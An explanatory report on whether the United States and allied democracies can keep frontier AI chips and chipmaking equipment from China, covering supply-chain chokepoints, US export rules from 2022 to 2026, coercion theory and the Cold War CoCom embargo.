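# Can a coalition of democracies sustain export controls on frontier AI compute?

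## What is being controlled, and who makes it?

Export controls are government rules that limit what firms may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Several of its allies have adopted some similar controls. The controls target frontier AI compute, meaning the advanced chips, and the data centres full of them, that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, described America as a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export-control law by CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats her remark as a plain outline of American strategy.

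The United States cannot carry out that strategy alone. American firms lead in chip design, but CSIS points out that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control other steps that China needs just as much. The consultancy Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before it reaches its buyer. Whether a group of democracies can keep frontier AI compute from China for years therefore depends first on which firms do which part of the work.

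### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia, the Californian market leader, owns no chip factories. Its engineers describe a circuit in code, and design software turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software.

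A factory then prints the layout onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist; other machines etch the exposed pattern, lay down new films and look for defects. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Immersion deep ultraviolet machines (immersion DUV) use 193-nanometre light and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image, while extreme ultraviolet machines (EUV) use 13.5-nanometre light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and it depends on German optics and lasers. American and Japanese firms make most of the other tools, and Japanese firms lead in wafers and photoresist.

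Most accelerator designers send their layouts to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research, which counts the market differently, put TSMC at 75% for the third quarter, Samsung of South Korea at about 6.4% and China's SMIC at about 5%, as Lahiri (2026) reports in *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. TSMC's share has grown quickly, from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

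An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies sell nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the published shares add up to 101%). Shaik's *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (2026) attributes Samsung's figure to Counterpoint. China has a maker of ordinary memory, CXMT. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that CXMT took 9% of third-quarter revenue from all DRAM, the general class of working memory that includes HBM. Counterpoint expects that share to slip as the Korean firms begin to ship their newest HBM.

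Packaging plants join the processor and memory on a single base, and capacity for this step has also become scarce. Assemblers then mount the packages in servers, and cloud companies install the servers in data centres and rent out computing time on them.

| Step | Leading firms | Position, or share of revenue | Supplier in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom (US) | Nvidia leads | Yes: Huawei, Cambricon |
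| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German parent) | These three dominate | Partly: Empyrean |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | ASML is the sole supplier of EUV | Older types only: SMEE. No commercial EUV |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | A few strong firms for each type of tool | Yes: Naura, AMEC |
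| Materials | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Japan leads in wafers and photoresist | Partly: wafers and simpler photoresists |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4% of all foundry revenue, Q3 2026 | Yes: SMIC, about 5% |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026 | CXMT has 9% of all DRAM, Q3 2026, but no visible share of HBM |
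| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads for AI chips | Yes: JCET, Tongfu |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Many assemblers compete | Yes: Inspur, Lenovo |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | These three lead | Yes: Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |

China has a supplier of some kind at almost every step, but that does not mean it can do without foreign suppliers. A chokepoint is a step that buyers cannot skip and that very few suppliers can provide. EUV lithography is the clearest example, and the most advanced fabrication and HBM come close. Server assembly and cloud rental are not chokepoints, because many firms in many countries can provide them.

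The foundry figures cover every sort of contract chip, including those for cars and refrigerators, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI processors and are a poor guide to how many accelerators SMIC could make. Revenue shares also change with prices and demand. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, added up TrendForce's numbers for the three largest Chinese foundries and found a combined share of 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022. UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) reports his figures and his explanation that Chinese foundries have built a lot of capacity for older chips, while the market's growth has come from advanced ones. SMIC's revenue rose by 20% in the second quarter, and its share rose from 5.1% to 5.4%.

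### Finished chips, equipment and remote access

Governments can try to deny China three different things along this chain, and each denial works at its own speed.

A ban on finished chips stops new deliveries the day it takes effect, but it does not remove chips already in Chinese data centres, and buyers who see a ban coming stockpile them beforehand. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a leading open model in May 2024, nineteen months after the first American ban. CSIS cites reports that DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia A100 chips stockpiled before the ban. DeepSeek trained its later reasoning model, R1, on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without restriction until October 2023. A ban therefore starts to limit Chinese developers a year or two after it stops deliveries, and the effect grows as rivals elsewhere install newer chips that China cannot buy.

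Equipment controls take longer still to have an effect, because a lithography machine that China fails to obtain this year reduces its chip output only in the years when the machine would have been running. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an argument for a new allied control regime, nonetheless ranks equipment controls as the most decisive instrument, because they limit what China can make for itself as well as what it can buy. The article also shows how delay weakens them. The United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in 2023, but Dutch licensing did not cover the older immersion DUV machines until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime. The firms use these machines for multi-patterning, which means exposing one layer several times, with the pattern slightly shifted, to print finer lines than a single exposure allows.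 Each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error, but the method works. Governments can act more quickly on equipment that China already owns by restricting servicing, meaning the maintenance, spare parts and software updates that installed machines need.

Remote access is the third thing. A Chinese company that is barred from buying an accelerator can rent one in another country. For years American law left this route largely open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and administers export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National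 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A cloud provider can cut off a customer almost immediately, because it keeps the hardware and can close the account. For that reason, some supporters of tight controls prefer renting to selling. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung proposes that American companies lease computing power to Chinese customers under licence, because they could end a lease during a crisis, while a chip sold to a Chinese data centre stays there for good. The argument holds only if the provider knows who its customer is, and Chung cites reports that companies under a chip ban had gained access to restricted Nvidia hardware on Amazon's cloud through intermediaries.

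### How a control works in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US president authority over exports of sensitive technology and directs him to exercise it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The basic instrument is the export licence, which is government permission for a particular sale. The seller tells the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what the item is, who will receive it and how the buyer will use it, then waits for a decision.

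A licence requirement can restrict exports without banning them, and its effect depends largely on the standard officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a problem. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption. The October 2023 rules applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips for China and a presumption of approval to the same chips for many other destinations, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). An administration can thus loosen a control a great deal by changing the standard of review while keeping the licence requirement.

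Whether a chip needs a licence depends on performance thresholds. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800. An Nvidia H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, based on a TechCrunch calculation, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of these chips.

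Any numerical threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design products that fall just below it. The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded the performance threshold and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia cut the exchange speed and kept selling to China, and BIS concluded that the altered chips were nearly as good for training AI models. A year after the first rule, BIS dropped the speed test and added a threshold for performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area. The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted large one.

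Other rules depend on the buyer or the intended use. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to companies and institutions on the Entity List, such as Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. End-use rules cover otherwise ordinary goods meant for a sensitive activity. In 2022 BIS wrote such a rule for advanced chip production in China, which it defined as production of logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage of 128 layers or more; it has since revised the definition twice. A companion rule requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before they help such production, even if no American product is involved. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American licensing to goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology.

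### The American rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts this first rule and amends its equipment provisions.
- October 2023: BIS changed the chip thresholds and extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
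- 2 December 2024: BIS brought HBM and further equipment under control, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises, and it added 140 companies to the Entity List.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips with exemptions for close allies. Nvidia attacked it as "unprecedented and misguided", Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. A separate rule on Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging firms new procedures for checking their customers.
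- 13 May 2025: The Trump administration instructed BIS not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before it was due to apply, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year, to 9 November 2026 unless it extended the pause, a rule that spread Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Chung describes the suspension as one side of a trade for relief from Chinese controls on rare earths.
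- 15 January 2026: BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) attached conditions, among them independent testing of the chips in the United States.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still applied, which the end of the AI Diffusion Rule had left in doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
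- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access took effect and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records.

Between May 2025 and January 2026, the US government dropped one rule, paused another and softened a third. In November 2026, it imposed a control that previous administrations had not.

### What it would mean to sustain the controls

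The coalition consists of the democracies whose firms supply indispensable steps: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, with Germany as a supplier of components. Just Security names the same six as founding members of a new control regime. Chung would add Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia. Some of these governments are important for enforcement, especially Singapore and Malaysia, because chips pass through their ports and run in their data centres. But they do not control a step that China would struggle to replace, so counting them would overstate the coalition's strength at its chokepoints. Park (2026) points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that even the smaller group faces a difficulty, because the costs of the controls fall unevenly on its members.

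A reasonable period for judging whether the coalition can sustain the controls is five years, from December 2026 to the end of 2031. That is long enough for the effect of equipment controls to show in Chinese output. It also includes the start of a new American presidential term in January 2029, so the controls would have to outlast the administration that now runs them.

It also needs a gap to preserve. Chung writes that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. How many years behind that puts China depends on how fast the American stock grows. China is about 3.3 years behind if that stock doubles every year, but only 2.1 years behind if it triples. Time is therefore the steadier measure, and Raimondo's "couple years" is a standard that the American government chose for itself. The controls succeed if, throughout the five years, the frontier AI compute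 that Chinese companies can use stays at or below what the United States had two years earlier.

Leakage is limited by the need to keep China's stock of compute below what the United States had two years earlier. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. If the American stock doubles every year, it was 25 units two years ago, so Chinese companies could gain another 15 before the controls failed. If it triples every year, it was 11 units, and they could gain only about 1. Smuggled chips, chips licensed by Washington, capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad and accelerators made in China all count toward that limit. A single lapse can use up much of it. Chung says Huawei obtained millions of advanced chips through a compliance failure at TSMC.

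The ratio of ten is one author's rough estimate of the chips each country owns, so it excludes those that Chinese firms rent elsewhere. A good AI model also depends on more than compute. CSIS judged China's AI industry still competitive with America's more than two years after the first controls, and a Chinese laboratory that uses its chips more efficiently can narrow the gap in models even if the gap in hardware stays the same. Export controls act on hardware, so their success or failure has to be measured by the hardware gap. Under this definition, they can also fail without any smuggling if Chinese factories close the gap themselves.

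## Why does combined power not amount to control?

The coalition's six members together have a much larger economy than China and spend far more on their armed forces. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that they would produce about $44 trillion of goods and services that year at market exchange rates, against about $19 trillion for China. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices, the gap narrows to about $50 trillion against $41 trillion. The six countries' military spending in 2024 totalled about $1.2 trillion, against an estimated $314 billion for China, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

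This sum of output and military strength is the coalition's aggregate power. Having a lot of it does not guarantee that the coalition can decide which machines China may buy. The Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, accounts for about 3% of the group's output and 2% of its military spending. If the Dutch left, the coalition would be almost as strong as before but would lose its strongest means of restricting Chinese chipmaking.

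### The case for scale

Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, call their version of the argument "allied scale". The subtitle of their essay, as ChinaTalk gives it, presents such scale as the way to offset "Beijing's Enduring Advantages". In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi argues from history that among industrial states of similar productivity, the larger ones tend to win over time. Britain industrialised first, but its share of world manufacturing fell by half between 1870 and 1910 as Germany and the United States, with bigger home markets, overtook it.

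Doshi puts America today in Britain's position. China has four times its population, twice its manufacturing capacity and an economy 25 to 30% larger at purchasing-power parity. The picture changes once he adds Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union to the American side. That group has more than twice China's output at purchasing-power parity, makes about half of the world's manufactures to China's third, and spends more than twice as much on defence. (Estimates of Chinese military spending vary a great deal with the budgets they include and the prices they assume, so ratios from different sources do not match.)

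Doshi lists harmonised export controls among the things the allies have yet to build, along with joint industrial policy and a promise to respond together when Beijing puts economic pressure on one of them. He does not claim that the allies' combined size alone would stop a sale to China.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a similar strategy, which he called "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, writes that it is gaining support in American and allied circles and that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also calls it "entente".

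Amodei wants a clear lead because he fears a close race. If the United States and China were neck and neck, he told ChinaTalk, both would find it rational to keep pushing and nothing would hold them back. His company, Anthropic, hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and ties that goal to export controls, among other policies. In July 2026 he again called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in such controls, because they would deprive competing Chinese laboratories of chips.

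Anthropic's own evidence concerns chokepoints more than combined size. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony by the company's head of national security, Chhabra (2025) lists areas in which China is ahead. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as America. It trains far more science and engineering graduates, and its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's. He says China lags meaningfully only in compute. The best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their makers probably produce a hundred times as many. Chhabra therefore asks Congress to guard a few products that China cannot make. By that argument, India and Mexico add almost nothing to a coalition's control, though they add a good deal to Doshi's totals.

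### Position and jurisdiction

Political scientists call the use of such positions weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which describes the world economy as nodes, such as banks, firms and internet exchanges, and the ties between them.

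Over time a few nodes acquire most of the connections. New users tend to join the node that already has the most, because a payment system or a platform is worth more to each user when others use it too. Operators of busier nodes also learn more from their work. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut off a rival, which they call the chokepoint effect.

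The paper distinguishes network power from two older ideas. Market power comes from the size of a country's economy and the value of access to its consumers. Bilateral dependence arises when one country relies on another for a good and has no substitute supplier. Network power also requires domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies through which a country can give the hub orders.

Farrell and Newman's two test cases show why the institutions matter. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, and the United States and its allies can legally get information from it and shut foreign banks out of it. Farrell and Newman expect this joint control to work only "so long as they agree". On the internet, the United States could, without asking any ally, oblige American companies to hand over information, but no law let it order them to exclude another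 country. The United States had the same economy and armed forces in both cases, but it could cut others off only in finance.

With chipmaking machines, this power is split among different parties. ASML holds the position in the network, and the Dutch government has the original power to license its exports. The US government most wants to keep the machines from China, and it can fall back on the foreign direct product rule.

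China showed in 2025 that a country can use a chokepoint just as well as a coalition with more combined power. Doshi said at Stanford that China's dominance in refined rare earths effectively forced Washington to retreat from parts of its own trade and export-control policy (Stanford FSI, *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*). Allied military power and economic output did not help because the United States needed refined rare earths from China.

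Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, and cite only anecdotes suggesting that the same process occurs in supply chains. Chokepoints could be shorter-lived in manufacturing, because a Chinese factory can replace a foreign etching machine with a domestic one even if nobody else does, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT for another system needs its counterparties to move too. ASML's long experience is hard to copy, but machines like ASML's would be useful to China even if no other country bought them.

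### One refusal or all of them

A factory cannot make an advanced AI processor if it lacks even one essential input, so the coalition can stop production by blocking a single input. But blocking an input requires all of its suppliers to refuse to sell, because the buyer needs only one willing seller.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this asymmetry matters. One country is the sole supplier of step A and refuses to sell with probability 0.95. Three countries compete to supply step B, and each refuses with probability 0.9. If the countries decide independently, all three suppliers of step B refuse with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. China obtains both inputs only if both denials fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.01, so at least one step is denied with probability of about 0.99.

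Step B is an unreliable chokepoint, but it removes nearly three-quarters of the risk that step A leaves. A fourth independent supplier at step B, as willing to refuse as the others, would lower the chance that all of them refuse from 0.73 to 0.66. A large, loyal ally that supplies neither input would not change any of these probabilities, however much it added to the coalition's output or navy.

The 0.99 depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold. The first is that refusals would end independently of one another. An American president might trade the controls away in a deal with Beijing, or Chinese retaliation might frighten several suppliers in the same month. A 10% chance of an event that ends every refusal at once would lower the probability of denial from 0.99 to 0.89. More chokepoints would barely help, since a third step as reliable as step B would raise the probability only to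 0.90.

The example also describes a single decision, while the test for this coalition lasts five years. Suppose the same odds apply independently each year. The probability of refusing in all five years is 0.77 for the sole supplier and 0.21 for the three rivals together. The probability that at least one of the two steps stays closed throughout is 0.82. A step has to stay closed for all five years because a machine sold in one lax year will keep printing chips for many more.

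Leakage causes a different problem, because a finished accelerator already contains the work of every upstream step. The coalition must therefore close three routes: making chips, buying them and renting them. Controlling lithography does nothing to close the second and third. If the coalition closes the first with probability 0.99, as in the example, and each of the others with probability 0.9, it closes all three with probability 0.80.

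Finally, China may stop needing the coalition for one of the steps. If Chinese toolmakers master step A, the coalition is left with only step B and its value of 0.73, even though no ally has changed its policy.

### The last few per cent

These probabilities are based on each step being either fully open or fully closed. In practice, a control usually cuts off only part of the supply, and the damage depends heavily on how much still gets through.

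Economists often describe imperfect substitutes with a constant-elasticity model. Its main parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers: when one supplier's relative price rises by 1%, buyers cut their relative purchases from it by about σ%. The lowest cost of one unit of the combined input is

P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where pₖ is the price that supplier k charges and aₖ is a weight for how useful its product is. Each supplier's term, divided by the whole sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share s refuse to sell, the sum shrinks to (1−s) of its old size. The effective price of the input is then multiplied by

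(1−s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

| Share of supply lost | Price multiplier, σ = 2 | Price multiplier, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |

A buyer with a fixed budget gets proportionally less of the input. If σ is 2, the buyer keeps a tenth of what it had under 90% denial and a hundredth under 99% denial, so raising denial from 90% to 99% cuts what China can obtain by a factor of ten. If σ is 5, the same increase matters much less, because the buyer keeps somewhat more than half under 90% denial and about a third under 99%.

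The same arithmetic shows why one defector does so much harm within a step. Samsung has about a third of HBM revenue. If it kept selling to China while the other two makers refused, the effective price would roughly triple with σ at 2 but rise by only about 30% with σ at 5. The model also holds Samsung's price constant, but HBM is scarce and would probably become more expensive unless Samsung diverted output to China from its other customers.

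*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds this expression into a model of how a dominant country, the hegemon, pressures others. The hegemon threatens to withhold the inputs it controls unless the target does what it asks. The target gives in as long as obeying costs less than losing the inputs. The hegemon's power over the target is therefore the gap between the target's profits with the inputs and its profits without them, after it has rearranged its purchases as best it can. That gap widens steeply as the hegemon's share approaches 100%. In finance, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger write, a fall in the American-led coalition's share from 90% to 80% would mean "an enormous loss of power".

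Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a rival supplying even 10% of an input gives a medium-sized economy enough of an alternative to resist much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it seized Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a rather muted effect.

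How far this carries over to chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which nobody knows well. For their main estimates, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for financial services and at 6 for everything else. Losing 99% of foreign supply multiplies the price by more than 360 at the lower value and by 2.5 at the higher one. The higher value is an average over a vast range of goods, and an EUV machine surely has fewer substitutes than most of them, though multi-patterning on older machines is one. Substitution also tends to get easier the longer buyers have to redesign their products.

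The table leaves out what the buyer makes at home, which Clayton and colleagues treat separately. Home production limits the damage. Suppose Chinese firms already take a fifth of Chinese spending at some step, and the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign products is 2. If every foreign supplier refuses to sell, the effective price rises fivefold, and stricter enforcement cannot raise it further. A state that wants the chips badly enough can subsidise its manufacturers to cover part of that increase.

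Large countries can fall back on more domestic production, and estimates of coalition power seem to reflect this. Clayton and colleagues calculated the power of an "American Coalition" that includes the United States, the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Of the thirteen target countries in their chart, China is the one over which the coalition has the least power. The data are from 2019, before the AI chip controls, and the categories are too broad to show individual products such as lithography machines. The result is still a problem for the argument from aggregate power, because it suggests that the coalition's trade as a whole gives it less leverage over China than over Mexico, Thailand or Turkey.

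The model deals with threats, which don't have to be carried out if they work. A hegemon in the model can even gain by promising restraint, because other countries then see less need to build alternatives. The chip controls mostly work differently. Their stated purpose is to keep China behind, so they deny it chips from the start, and China has little to gain by complying. This gives it a strong incentive to find substitutes. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to the American semiconductor controls with more domestic research and development. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less.

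The theory also gives some support to advocates of selling chips to China. In the model, cheap exports discourage foreigners from developing rival products, and these advocates similarly argue that sales would keep China dependent on American hardware. Chung rejects this argument in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* because Beijing will almost certainly pursue its own chips whatever America sells. The model tends to support his objection, since a government that expects coercion has good reason to subsidise a domestic alternative even while imports are cheap. Sales could still slow private firms' switch to Chinese chips, depending on how firmly Beijing directs their purchases.

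### What wealth and armies can buy

The coalition's governments can subsidise new factories, compensate exporters for lost sales and fund the research that keeps their firms ahead. They can also offer exporters replacement markets, which is easiest while AI companies elsewhere are short of chips and memory, because a supplier that turns away a Chinese order then has another customer. Toolmakers are in a harder position, since China has been a very large buyer of their machines and few other customers could buy as many at short notice.

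The coalition could afford to cover the losses from export controls. China imported over $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, according to Chhabra. That is less than 1% of the six countries' yearly output, and the controls cover only part of that trade. But the coalition has no common treasury. The losses fall on particular companies and towns, while every member benefits from slowing China down, whether or not its own firms gave anything up, so each government would prefer that the others refuse the sales.

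A large economy can also put pressure on its partners. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with the example of ASML. Washington could press the company to stop selling to China, or it could press the Dutch government to stop the sales. In the paper's model, pressure on firms works well when there are many small ones, because each ignores the effect of its own compliance on the others. ASML is a single firm, so that advantage is slight in its case. Pressure on a government has a different advantage, because the hegemon can combine its leverage over several industries to back a demand about one of them. Threats against unrelated Dutch exports could in principle get the government to restrict lithography sales.

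A hegemon's leverage over an ally is probably the closest that aggregate power comes to control. But the ally still weighs what it would lose by refusing against what it would lose by agreeing, and it may refuse. If the hegemon uses its leverage to secure controls on lithography, it also has less left for its other demands.

Military strength is even harder to convert into control over exports. No one in The Hague believes that the United States would use force over an export licence. Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection, but that would damage the coalition more than the disputed sale would. An ally that felt less safe, especially Taiwan, which faces the threat of a Chinese attack, would have more reason to avoid offending Beijing. Protection does give allies a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but Washington also relies on that goodwill for many other purposes,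 from defence budgets to tariffs. Recent American policy has also reduced it. Doshi notes that President Trump has raised tariffs on allies, threatened to seize territory from a NATO member and suggested that American troops might leave Germany, and that partners now talk openly of reducing their exposure to the United States.

Competition with China also matters more to American security than to that of its allies, while trade with China matters more to the economies of Europe and East Asia than to America's, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out in a critique of the more confident claims for weaponized interdependence. The paper describes the chip industry as about as favourable a case as the theory could have, but still predicts that the coalition will weaken. It argues that Washington will be tempted to extend its restrictions beyond the real chokepoints, and that allies will then be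 less willing to enforce any of them. Meanwhile, China will have had more time to adapt.

Size matters most over the long term. Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and in Doshi's account the larger powers won over decades. A country with China's engineers, factories and home market can afford to duplicate production steps that a smaller country would have to keep paying others for. The coalition can fund research that keeps its products ahead in the meantime, but its wealth does not oblige any member to withhold those products from China.

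## What did the Cold War export committee achieve?

Western governments have tried once before to jointly withhold technology from a rival, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which ran from 1949 to 1994. Its members agreed not to sell arms and certain civilian goods to the Soviet Union and its allies, and for much of that time they applied the same rules to China.

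### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) doubted that CoCom's founders had ever written their understanding down. The United States, Britain and France agreed on the outline and brought in Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. The seven began work in Paris in January 1950, and eight more countries had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain followed in 1985. Australia was the last to join, in April 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. Secrecy suited governments that did not want to defend an embargo in parliament, and West German officials expected the committee to collapse if anyone tried to make it official.

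Members kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They argued almost entirely about the industrial list, which had three grades. A company needed the committee's permission for each sale of a first-grade item. It could sell second-grade items up to a set quantity, and third-grade items in any quantity as long as its government monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. These counts are outsiders' estimates and a crude measure of strictness, since one entry might cover a single alloy and another a whole class of computers.

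A company that wanted an exception to the controls applied to its own government, which could take the request to the committee in Paris. Every member had to agree, so one objection was enough to stop a sale. Adding an item to the control list also required every member's agreement, which made the list hard to tighten.

The committee's decisions were not legally binding, and each country policed its own companies. The committee relied on exporters to report sales to their governments, and on governments to report them to the committee in Paris. CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short summary from the early 1980s, calls this self-reporting perhaps the committee's greatest weakness. A member could also invoke its national interest and export over the others' objections. That had happened only about a dozen times by 1979, but governments often did not bring awkward cases to the committee.

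Members approved most of the requests they saw. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. Yet 419 of the requests came from American companies, and computers, a market the United States dominated, made up 63% of the value that members approved. The total value of exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. A high approval rate does not prove that the embargo was weak, because few companies would apply for a sale that was sure to be refused. The United States still refused outright to allow the sale of some large machines, including an advanced computer worth about $13 million, Time reported.

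At first the United States could back its demands with aid. It gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in 1949, when the region's trade with Eastern Europe was $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, but no president ever carried out the threat. CoCom outlasted this leverage by almost four decades, so American aid cannot be the only reason its members stayed.

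### The effect on Soviet computing

The Soviet Union stayed behind in computing throughout the CoCom years. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead, early 1985 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
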